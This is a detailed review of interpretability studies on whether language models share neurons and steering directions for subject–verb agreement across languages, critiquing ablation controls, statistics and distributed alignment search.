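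Localization can also select neurons that have no special importance for a task. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) used it to look for neurons involved in mathematics and in reasoning about other people's beliefs. Removing the selected neurons lowered performance no more than removing random ones. On one mathematics test, removing the least active neurons lowered performance the most. Localized neurons therefore need an ablation test before we can treat them as part of the mechanism.

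### What happened when the researchers removed the neurons?

For English, Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran that test. They used BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 minimal pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they found the neurons using half of the pairs, removed them, and measured on the other half how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The table shows the average loss over all phenomena and seven models, in percentage points:

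| Neurons removed | Loss with localized neurons | Loss with random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1%, set to an average | 7.88 | 5.82 |

In the first two rows, removing the localized neurons has about five times the effect of removing random ones. At 5%, the difference nearly disappears, probably because removing that many neurons damages the model whichever ones they are.

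The contrast is also weak in the last row. The researchers gave every removed neuron the same value, the average over all neurons in all layers, whereas ordinary mean ablation gives each neuron its own average. In five of the models, this value was so close to zero that the method was practically the same as setting the neurons to zero. The increase in the random loss, from 1.68 to 5.82, must therefore come mostly from the other two models, GPT2-XL and Gemma, at an average of about 14 points each. In at least one of them, setting randomly chosen neurons to a fixed value was evidently very harmful, so this row is weak evidence about whether the localized neurons are special.

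The models also differed a great deal. Setting 1% of neurons to zero caused a loss of 20.91 points in Gemma, 12.72 in Mistral, 0.76 in DeepSeek, and between 3.9 and 5.6 in the other four. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average would be 3.9 instead of 7.61. Fortunately, the comparisons between languages all use Gemma, where the neurons had the largest effect.

These ablations don't show that the neurons are specific to one phenomenon. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the effect of removing them with that of removing random neurons, but didn't report whether removing the neurons for subject–verb agreement leaves the rest of the model's grammar intact. The random neurons also came from all layers, whereas the localized ones often cluster in a few, so random neurons from the same layers would be a fairer control.

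The most stable lists did not have the largest effects either. For some phenomena, the two halves of the data gave almost the same list of neurons, but removing those neurons did not cause a significantly larger loss. High overlap between two lists, whether from two halves of the data or from two languages, is therefore a poor guide to how much those neurons matter.

### Different kinds of agreement within English

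In English, verbs are not the only words that agree. A determiner such as "these" agrees with its noun, and a pronoun such as "themselves" agrees with the noun it refers to, which linguists call anaphor agreement. BLiMP has several phenomena of each kind. The table gives the average overlap between the lists for two phenomena, where 1% is expected by chance:

| Kind of agreement | Correct and incorrect example | Same kind | Other kinds of agreement | Other grammar |
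|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | these books / these book | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject and verb | the author laughs / the author laugh | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Anaphor | the girls saw themselves / the girls saw herself | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

Each kind of agreement shares about three times as many neurons with the other kinds as with the rest of grammar. Most groups of phenomena in BLiMP are much less coherent. Phenomena involving irregular word forms, for instance, share slightly fewer neurons with one another than with phenomena in other groups. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category for these models.

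Some of the overlap may have nothing to do with grammar. As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in correct sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar correct. They then looked for neurons that distinguished the original sentences from the altered ones. On average, these had a 13.3% overlap with the agreement neurons. The researchers point out that this is less than the overlap between different kinds of agreement. However, it is more than the overlap between agreement and other grammar. Some "agreement neurons" may respond to any change of word, or to slightly unusual wording.

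The table also gives a baseline for comparing languages. Two English tests of subject–verb agreement share only 40% of their neurons on average, so a new type of sentence can change most of the neurons identified, even within English.

### English, Russian and Chinese

The comparison between English, Russian and Chinese used a separate benchmark for each language. In Gemma, agreement neurons overlapped by an average of 9.99% between Russian and English and 2.22% between Chinese and English, where chance is again 1%. The neurons found in two halves of the same language's data overlapped by an average of 66% in Russian, 82% in Chinese and 83% in English, so noise explains only a small part of the gap between languages.

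The overlap expected by chance may be well above 1%, however, because the neurons for subject–verb agreement in English cluster in the final layers. If the Russian and English lists were drawn at random from Gemma's last three layers, which have 7,680 neurons, they would share 870 / 7,680, or 11%, which is more than the overlap found. Over the last ten layers, the figure would be 3.4%. Shuffling the neurons within each layer and recalculating the overlap would test whether this clustering explains the result.

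The overlap with English phenomena that don't involve agreement is a more realistic baseline than 1%:

| Agreement in | Kind | Overlap with English agreement | Overlap with other English grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | Subject and predicate | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| Russian | Anaphor | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Russian | Noun phrase | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| Russian | Floating quantifier (a word like "all" in "the guests all left") | 10.9% | 5.3% |
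| Chinese | Classifier and noun | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Chinese | Anaphor, number | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Chinese | Anaphor, gender | 0.9% | 1.1% |

By this measure, about half of the overlap between Russian and English is specific to agreement. Even this baseline may be too low, because the neurons for several of the other English phenomena are mostly in early layers and so can't overlap with neurons in late layers.

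The subject–predicate row is the most relevant to our question, and it has the lowest overlap of the four Russian rows. But it compares Russian verb agreement with every kind of English agreement, including determiner–noun agreement such as "these books", so it doesn't measure the overlap between Russian and English verb agreement. Within Russian, the subject–predicate phenomena shared 21% of their neurons with one another, 22% with other kinds of agreement and 16% with the rest of grammar, so subject–verb agreement hardly stands out as a separate category in Gemma.

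The Chinese rows don't concern verbs, because Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects. The classifier items test the word that comes between a number and a noun, which depends on the kind of thing the noun refers to. "Three books" is *sān běn shū*, with the classifier *běn*, and it would be wrong to use *zhī*, the classifier for animals. The pronoun items test number and gender, as some English items do, but their overlap with English agreement is at chance level.

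We therefore can't conclude from these figures that Russian shares more with English because its grammar is more similar. The Russian items test rules much like the English ones, and the Chinese items mostly don't. According to *RuBLiMP* (2024), which introduced the Russian benchmark, the sentences also come from different sources: ordinary texts for Russian, a dictionary and templates for English, and annotated texts combined with templates for Chinese. This difference should reduce the overlap between Russian and English, so it is more notable that Russian still overlaps with English more than Chinese does.

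### From no overlap to 72% across 90 languages

For a fairer comparison, the researchers used MultiBLiMP, which tests the same rule in every language. Jumelet and colleagues built it automatically from text in which linguists have marked the grammar of each sentence. Their program finds a verb with a noun as its subject and replaces one word with a form that breaks the agreement. It keeps at most 100 pairs for each condition, such as a plural subject before its verb, and favors a mix of easy and hard sentences. MultiBLiMP contains 128,321 minimal pairs in 101 languages, 90 of which have pairs for number agreement between subject and verb.

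Those 90 languages form 4,005 pairs. In Gemma, the overlap between two languages' lists ranged from zero, for example between Tamil and Breton, to 71.84%, between Serbo-Croatian and Czech. That highest figure exceeds the 66% average overlap between two halves of the data for a single Russian phenomenon. As far as we can tell from this method, Serbo-Croatian and Czech seem to use almost the same neurons.

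Kryvosheieva and colleagues then compared the 57 languages for which lang2vec, a database of language features, has complete information on grammar. The similarity of two languages is the cosine similarity of their lists of grammatical features. After leaving out ten pairs with faulty values, they had 1,586 pairs. The Spearman correlation between similarity and overlap was 0.46. This measure compares ranks, so it would be 1 if ranking the pairs by similarity gave the same order as ranking them by overlap.

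A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ranks (0.46² = 0.21). The trend is clear, but many pairs don't follow it. All the languages here have some number agreement on verbs, so the trend doesn't merely reflect the contrast Gidi and colleagues found between languages with and without visible agreement.

The published p-value, about 10⁻⁸³, is much too small because it was calculated as if the 1,586 language pairs were independent. The pairs come from only 57 languages, each of which appears in up to 56 pairs, so one language with an unusual list can shift all of its pairs. Shuffling the language names many times and recalculating the correlation each time would give a realistic p-value. The correlation of 0.46 might well remain significant.

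### What else could explain the trend?

The position of the verb could produce part of the trend. In Tamil the verb usually comes at the end of the sentence, so the last token is at or near the verb. In Breton the verb comes early, as in the MultiBLiMP sentence *Ne lennan-me ket al lizher* ("I'm not reading the letter"), where several words follow the verb *lennan*. Gemma may use different neurons to respond to an error that has just appeared than to one several words back. Word order is part of what makes two languages' grammar similar, so measuring every sentence at its last token could create a correlation even if Gemma processed the verb itself in the same way in each language.

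The lack of any overlap between Tamil and Breton fits this explanation. Two random lists of 870 neurons would share about nine, so an overlap of zero suggests that the neurons in the two lists are in different layers. Poor knowledge of either language is unlikely to be the reason, because the larger Gemma 3 27B chose the grammatical sentence for 98% of the Tamil pairs and 97% of the Breton pairs in tests by Jumelet and colleagues. Repeating the analysis with activations recorded at the verb, or at the token just after it, would show how much the position matters.

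The amount of test data is another possible cause. MultiBLiMP has 4,256 pairs for Czech and 3,286 for Serbo-Croatian, but only 382 for Tamil and 260 for Breton, including pairs for person and gender. With few pairs, the ranking is noisier, which lowers the overlap. On an English benchmark with only 40 pairs, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found less overlap between the neurons from the two halves of the data than between those from the full benchmark and those from BLiMP. Many of the languages with plenty of data are European languages with similar grammar, so noise alone could make similar languages appear to share more. Using the same number of pairs for every language would remove this difference.

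Languages with similar grammar also tend to share vocabulary, script and family history. Czech and Croatian, for example, both use the Latin alphabet and share many words from the same Slavic roots. In a different set of languages, Boguraev and colleagues found that grammatical similarity correlated with token overlap and with the proportion of words with a common origin, but they didn't have enough data to separate these factors. MultiBLiMP also has disproportionately many Indo-European languages, so the trend could largely be a contrast between pairs within that family and all other pairs. It would be more convincing if it also appeared among pairs of languages from different families.

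### Which ablation would settle the matter?

Kryvosheieva and colleagues call their analyses "primarily correlational" and say further interventions are needed to find out how important the shared neurons are. The most direct test would be to remove neurons identified using one language and look for agreement errors in another.

Czech and Serbo-Croatian would be a good place to start. Of the 870 neurons on each list, about 625 are on both and 245 are on only one. Researchers could remove 245 neurons at a time and measure agreement in both languages on new sentences:

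| 245 neurons removed | If the shared neurons choose the verb | If each language has its own neurons for this |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Errors in both languages | Few errors |
| Only on the Czech list | Few errors | Errors in Czech |
| Only on the Serbo-Croatian list | Few errors | Errors in Serbo-Croatian |
| Random, from the same layers | Few errors | Few errors |

A mixture of the two patterns would mean the mechanism is partly shared. The groups should have similar t values, because neurons on both lists probably rank higher and might do more harm for that reason alone. The researchers should also check that the model can still do other things in both languages, such as matching adjectives to nouns.

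Setting the shared neurons to the values they take when the subject has the other number would be even better than setting them to zero. The model should then move towards the other verb form in both languages.

To find out whether similar grammar matters, researchers would have to repeat this for many pairs of languages. For Czech and Polish, for example, they could divide the harm to Polish from removing the Czech neurons by the harm from removing Polish's own neurons. If grammar matters, this ratio should be higher for pairs with more similar grammar, even when the two languages share little vocabulary.

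Hindi, Urdu and Persian could help to separate the effects of grammar and script. Urdu has almost the same grammar as Hindi but a script close to that of Persian, and MultiBLiMP covers all three. If grammar matters more than script, removing the Hindi agreement neurons should cause more errors in Urdu than removing the Persian ones. Hindi and Urdu also share many everyday words, but the different scripts give those words different tokens. Serbo-Croatian would allow a stricter test of script, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic. Researchers could find the neurons using sentences in one alphabet, then remove them while the model processes the same sentences in the other.

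## Does an intervention learned in one language weaken in more distant languages?

An intervention learned in one language probably weakens in more distant languages, at least among Indo-European ones, but it is hard to say by how much. In four autoregressive models, Boguraev and colleagues found that directions for the verb's number also worked in other languages, and worked better when the two languages had similar grammar. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, tested a different kind of direction in a fifth model and found no reliable decline with distance. Rahbar also showed how poor measurements in distant languages can look like weak sharing.

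### Learning a direction in one language

Boguraev and colleagues use a framework called causal abstraction. It starts from a simple causal model of the task, in which one variable, the subject's number, determines the verb form. They hypothesize that some part of the language model plays the role of this variable. If so, giving that part the value it has in a plural sentence should produce a plural verb.

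The part can be a direction in the residual stream instead of a neuron or an attention head. To find it, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which starts from a random direction and repeats three steps:

1. Run the model on two sentences that differ only in the subject's number, such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet".
2. Give the first sentence's vector the second sentence's value along the current direction.
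3. Adjust the direction so that "are" becomes more probable. The model's own weights stay fixed.

To test an English direction in Spanish, they made the same swap between *El hombre cerca de la alacena* ("the man near the cupboard") and *Los hombres cerca de la alacena* ("the men near the cupboard"). They measured how far the model's preference moved from *es* ("is") to *son* ("are"), without further training on Spanish. On their logarithmic scale, a score of 2 means the odds of *son* against *es* became about 7.4 times as high.

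The four models were mGPT, tiny-aya-base and two sizes of Llama 3.2, with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. The agreement test covered 12 languages: English, German, Dutch, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Galician, Romanian, Russian, Bulgarian and Persian. All 12 are Indo-European, and half of them are Romance languages.

Boguraev and colleagues learned a separate direction at each layer for each of three positions (the subject, the preposition and the second noun). mGPT has 24 layers, so that makes 72 directions per language. Their statistical tests use the highest score over all layers at each position.

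### How well do the directions carry over?

In every model and at every position, the directions changed the verb in other languages significantly more than they affected the two controls (unrelated words such as "dog" and "give", and other constructions).

Swaps worked best at the subject in early layers, at the preposition in middle layers and at the second noun in late layers. We would expect this if attention carries the subject's number forward to the position where the model predicts the verb.

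The directions still transferred when the researchers replaced "is" and "are" with "has" and "have", and used the equivalent verbs in the other languages, so they are not tied to one verb. But the subjects stayed the same, so a direction could still be specific to "man" and "men" and their translations. Boguraev and colleagues argue against this by pointing out that transfer depends on how similar two languages' grammar is. That argument is fairly weak, since languages with similar grammar also tend to have similar vocabulary.

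Directions for pronoun gender ("James lied because he") and for embedded questions ("I know what she saw") had scores in other languages similar to those for number agreement, so number agreement does not transfer unusually well. Question directions had much higher scores in the language they were learned in, so a smaller share of their effect carried over.

### Distance, family and symmetry

To measure distance, Boguraev and colleagues compared the languages' grammatical features in lang2vec, the database that Kryvosheieva and colleagues used for unit overlap. They then predicted the transfer score from distance and model size, with a separate baseline for each source language, target language and model. The table shows the results for agreement:

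| Position of the swap | Change in score per standard deviation of distance | Models with significantly higher transfer between related languages | Clustering by family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | −0.58 | 2 of 4 | −0.18 to 0.24 |
| Preposition | −0.56 | 4 of 4 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Second noun | −0.43 | 1 of 4 | −0.23 to 0.12 |

A drop of 0.58 makes the factor by which the odds change 44% smaller, and a drop of 0.43 makes it 35% smaller. The decline was statistically significant at all three positions.

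Part of this slope may come from testing directions in the same language they were learned in. As described, the regression covers every pair of training and test languages, which would include 12 pairs of a language with itself, at a distance of zero. Those pairs should score highest because DAS trained on the test language, and they would make the slope steeper even if an English direction worked equally well in Dutch and Persian.

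The decline with distance may also be less statistically significant than reported, because the regression lets source languages differ in how well their directions work on average but not in how quickly the effect falls with distance. Boguraev and colleagues first tried a more flexible version, but it did not converge, so they simplified it.

Language family, meaning a branch of Indo-European such as Germanic or Romance, explains less than distance does. In the last column of the table, 1 would mean that each language's pattern of transfer is much closer to those of its own family than to those of any other family. Values near zero mean that the patterns barely group by family.

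The advantage of related languages also depended on the verb. It was significant in 7 of 12 comparisons with "is" and "are", but in only 2 with "has" and "have". Of the 38 ordered pairs of related languages, 30 are Romance, so this result mostly concerns Romance languages. The comparison somewhat understates the advantage because the related pairs are also included in the group they are compared with.

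We can't say which language pairs transferred best, because the paper gives averages, tests and maps of similar languages, but not the 132 separate results for each model. The researchers have released their learned directions and code, so others could compute those results.

The published results also do not show whether transfer is symmetric. In mGPT, languages whose directions worked well in other languages also tended to respond well to directions from them, with a correlation of 0.70. With only 12 languages, the 95% interval is wide, roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

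Transfer between two languages could still be asymmetric even if the correlation were perfect. For example, a French direction might work in German, a German one in Russian, and a Russian one in French, while none works in reverse. Each language's direction would then work in one other language, and one other language's direction would work in it, but no pair would be symmetric.

Boguraev and colleagues call languages that send and receive a lot of transfer "hubs". Hubs tended to have grammar similar to that of the other languages in the study (a correlation of 0.59), while the amount of training text was only weakly correlated with being a hub (0.23). But six of the 12 languages are Romance, so a Romance language is bound to be similar to many of the others, and a different sample could have different hubs.

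### How can a weak probe imitate a distance effect?

Rahbar's 17 languages include five that are not Indo-European: Finnish, Estonian, Turkish, Basque and Arabic. For each language, Rahbar trained a linear probe to distinguish correct from incorrect agreement in MultiBLiMP sentence pairs, using the vector at the verb in the middle layer of XGLM-1.7B as input. Testing each probe in the other 16 languages gives 272 ordered pairs of training and test languages.

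Accuracy in the other language fell with distance, with a correlation of −0.66. However, distant languages also had worse probes to begin with. The correlation between a probe's accuracy in its own language and that language's average distance from the others was −0.74:

| Language | Rank by distance from the other languages | Probe accuracy in its own language |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 1 | 49% |
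| Basque | 2 | 76% |
| Urdu | 3 | 43% |
| Hindi | 4 | 38% |
| Arabic | 5 | 50% |

Guessing would give 50%, so four of these five probes had learned nothing useful. The average over all 17 languages was 73%.

Suppose, for illustration, that distance has no effect and every probe keeps four-fifths of its accuracy above chance (50%) in any other language. An English probe with 80% accuracy in English would have 74% elsewhere, and a Turkish probe with 50% accuracy in Turkish would stay at 50%. Turkish is far from the other languages, so its 16 results would all combine a large distance with low accuracy. A graph of accuracy against distance would then slope downward even though distance had no effect.

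Leaving out the four failed probes removes 116 of the 272 pairs and weakens the correlation to −0.47. When Rahbar resampled the languages, the 95% interval for this value ran from −0.77 to +0.18. The correlation may have weakened because the failed probes caused part of the original decline, or because leaving them out removed four of the five most distant languages. That narrows the range of distances, which weakens a correlation even when the decline is real. Rahbar concludes that these data can't separate the two explanations.

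The amount of training data does not explain the failures, since sixteen probes were trained on 180 sentence pairs each and the Basque probe worked well with only 163. The Hindi probe's accuracy was significantly below chance, which suggests an error such as reversed labels or the wrong token. Removing Hindi hardly changes the correlations.

Boguraev and colleagues' regression partly guards against this problem because it has a baseline for each language. If Turkish directions were weak everywhere, the Turkish baseline, rather than distance, could account for this. Rahbar recommends a model of this kind as a stronger check.

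### Does steering weaken with distance?

Rahbar also steered the model by adding one language's probe direction to the activations while the model processed sentences in the same language or another. Rahbar measured how much this raised the probability of the correct sentence relative to the incorrect one, compared with adding random directions of the same size.

Steering a language with its own direction increased this ratio by 6.21 on a natural-log scale, or about 500-fold. With directions from other languages, the average increase was 2.85, or about 17-fold. The change was positive for 223 of the 272 pairs.

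The increase was slightly smaller for more distant languages, with a correlation of −0.22. Treating all 272 pairs as independent gives p = 0.0006, but they aren't independent, because each language appears in 32 of them. When Rahbar shuffled the language names instead, p rose to 0.155. Among the 13 languages with working probes, the correlation was only −0.09. The decline in probe accuracy remained significant in the shuffling test.

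However, random directions also had a somewhat more positive effect in distant languages (a correlation of +0.24, p = 0.081). Without the comparison to random directions, the effect of steering was almost unrelated to distance.

We should also be careful about concluding that the steering directions carry shared information about agreement. Averaged over the other languages, the directions from all 17 languages beat random ones, even though four of them came from failed probes. If a probe can't recognize agreement errors in Turkish, its direction should not help much with agreement in French. Perhaps any direction along which activations normally vary affects the model more than a random one. As a stricter control, Rahbar suggests steering with probes trained on shuffled labels.

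### How do the two studies compare?

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they test different things:

| | Boguraev and colleagues | Rahbar |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four | One |
| Languages | 12, all Indo-European | 17, five of them not Indo-European |
| What the direction distinguishes | Singular from plural | Correct from incorrect agreement |
| Intervention | Swap values between two sentences | Add a fixed vector |
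| Layer | The best one at each position | One middle layer |
| Outcome | Choice between two verb forms | Preference for the correct sentence |
| Decline with distance | Significant at all positions | Not significant |

Boguraev and colleagues test more directly whether languages share a number signal. Their swap changes the number and should turn a singular verb into a plural one. Rahbar adds the same vector after singular and plural subjects, so it can't strengthen the correct form in both cases simply by signalling "plural". But if most of a language's test sentences had singular subjects, the probe might partly learn to recognize singular verbs, and adding its direction would then usually favor the correct sentence.

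Rahbar found no significant trend, but this doesn't contradict Boguraev and colleagues' result. Rahbar's analysis treats languages rather than language pairs as the independent units and covers more distant languages, and a correlation of −0.22 from 17 languages is also compatible with a modest decline. However, Boguraev and colleagues' significant results for related languages, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.04, treat the pairs as independent. They might lose significance under a stricter test, as Rahbar's result with a p-value of 0.0006 did.

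The most useful next experiment would combine the two designs. Researchers could use DAS to learn number directions in Finnish, Turkish, Basque and Arabic as well as the original languages, exclude results where a direction is tested in the language it was learned in, and test the trend by shuffling language names.

### Could the learned direction create the effect?

DAS selects a direction that changes the verb, but that direction might work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this can happen even with a single direction.

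Take a vector with two coordinates. The first is −1 after singular subjects and +1 after plural ones, but the later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 in normal sentences, but the later layers would choose a plural verb if it rose to 1. The model normally gets the verb's number from elsewhere. DAS could then learn the diagonal direction, which combines the two coordinates:

| Sentence | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Verb |
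|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject | −1 | 0 | Singular |
| Singular subject, whole vector from the plural sentence | +1 | 0 | Singular |
| Singular subject, swap along the diagonal only | 0 | +1 | Plural |

Along the diagonal, the two sentences' values are −0.71 and +0.71. Replacing −0.71 with +0.71 adds 1 to both coordinates. Only the first coordinate differs between singular and plural, and only the second affects the verb, so swapping the diagonal component changes the verb even though swapping the whole vector does not.

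Successful transfer to another language doesn't rule this out. If German vectors have the same two coordinates, a direction learned in French will also change German verbs, even though the model doesn't normally use it in either language. Transfer would then show that the model has the same unused pathway in both languages.

DAS can produce effects unrelated to normal processing. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, trained it on 29 English tasks and then on versions with arbitrary answers, such as "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she". In Pythia-6.9B, DAS's average score fell from 9.95 to 2.48 after they subtracted the effect on the arbitrary answers. They also found effects in a newly initialized model. Boguraev and colleagues' control with "dog" and "give" doesn't address this problem, because it tests directions already trained on real verbs. It shows that those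 directions are specific to verbs, but not that the model normally uses them.

More flexible methods give weaker evidence. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that an unrestricted mapping can match almost any model to any causal explanation, and that non-linear mappings succeeded over 80% of the time in models with random weights. A single linear direction has much less freedom, which is a good reason for Boguraev and colleagues to use one.

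Liu and Chen tested the risk by adding artificial pathways to four models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. When the pathways involved individual neurons leaving their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on a pronoun task depended mainly on them. So DAS readily uses such a pathway if one exists. Their results for unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia suggest that such pathways rarely matter in those models, at least when they involve individual neurons. Makelov and colleagues also expect fewer illusions in the residual stream, where Boguraev and colleagues intervened, than inside feed-forward blocks.

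Exaggerated effects are more common than wholly artificial ones. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared DAS with swapping the whole vector, which involves no training, in 14 models on six English agreement tasks where only the subject's number changed. Just before the output, swapping the whole vector has the same effect as changing the subject. The median effect of the DAS direction there was 1.2 to 2.1 times as large, depending on the model, and the DAS effect was significantly larger in all 84 combinations of model and task.

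Part of the vector can have a larger effect than the whole because the rest may push the verb back towards its original form. DAS leaves out the part that pushes back, since its training objective always rewards making the new verb more probable. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the whole vector's effect instead, most of the excess effect disappeared.

Boguraev and colleagues trained DAS with the objective that produces the excess and didn't report the effect of swapping whole vectors, so some of their scores are probably too high. We can't tell whether this makes the decline with distance look steeper or shallower, because the excess could differ between languages. The simplest remedy would be to report both kinds of swap for every language. Another would be to use the difference between the average plural and singular vectors, since this direction doesn't depend on the verb. For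 the same reason, this objection applies less to the English direction that flips Spanish verbs in Gemma 2B.

### What do successful and failed transfers tell us?

A successful swap from French to German shows that German singular and plural sentences differ along the direction learned in French, and that changing the value along that direction affects the German verb. If swapping the whole vector has a similar-sized effect, the direction probably captures number information that the model uses in both languages. The attention heads that carry this information to the verb could still differ between the two languages.

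Partial transfer can mean that the directions are quite similar. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, for small changes, the effect of a swap along direction a is approximately

effect = (w · a) × (Δ · a),

where Δ is the difference between the two sentences' vectors and w is the direction in which the verb preference rises fastest. Suppose w and Δ both lie along the German number direction, and the French direction is at an angle φ to it. The French direction then has cos²φ times the effect of the German one:

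| Angle between the directions | Share of the effect |
|---|---|
| 0° | 100% |
| 30° | 75% |
| 45° | 50% |
| 60° | 25% |

In a space with 2,000 dimensions, two random directions would give an average transfer of only 0.05%, so even 25% would mean that the two directions are far closer than expected by chance. But a large excess in the German score would make this calculation unreliable.

Failed transfer is harder to interpret. The two languages may use unrelated number signals, but the direction may also fit its French training sentences too closely, or German verbs may be harder to change. The number signal may also be in a different layer or at a different word. For instance, French usually marks number on the article as well as the noun, while English "the" has only one form. Languages may also divide number differently, and Boguraev and colleagues point out that the Arabic dual could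 disrupt a direction learned in English.

Learning a new direction in German would help distinguish these cases. If each language's direction has a strong effect in that language but none in the other, the languages probably use different directions at that position. If even the German direction has little effect in German, testing the French direction in German can't show whether the languages share one.
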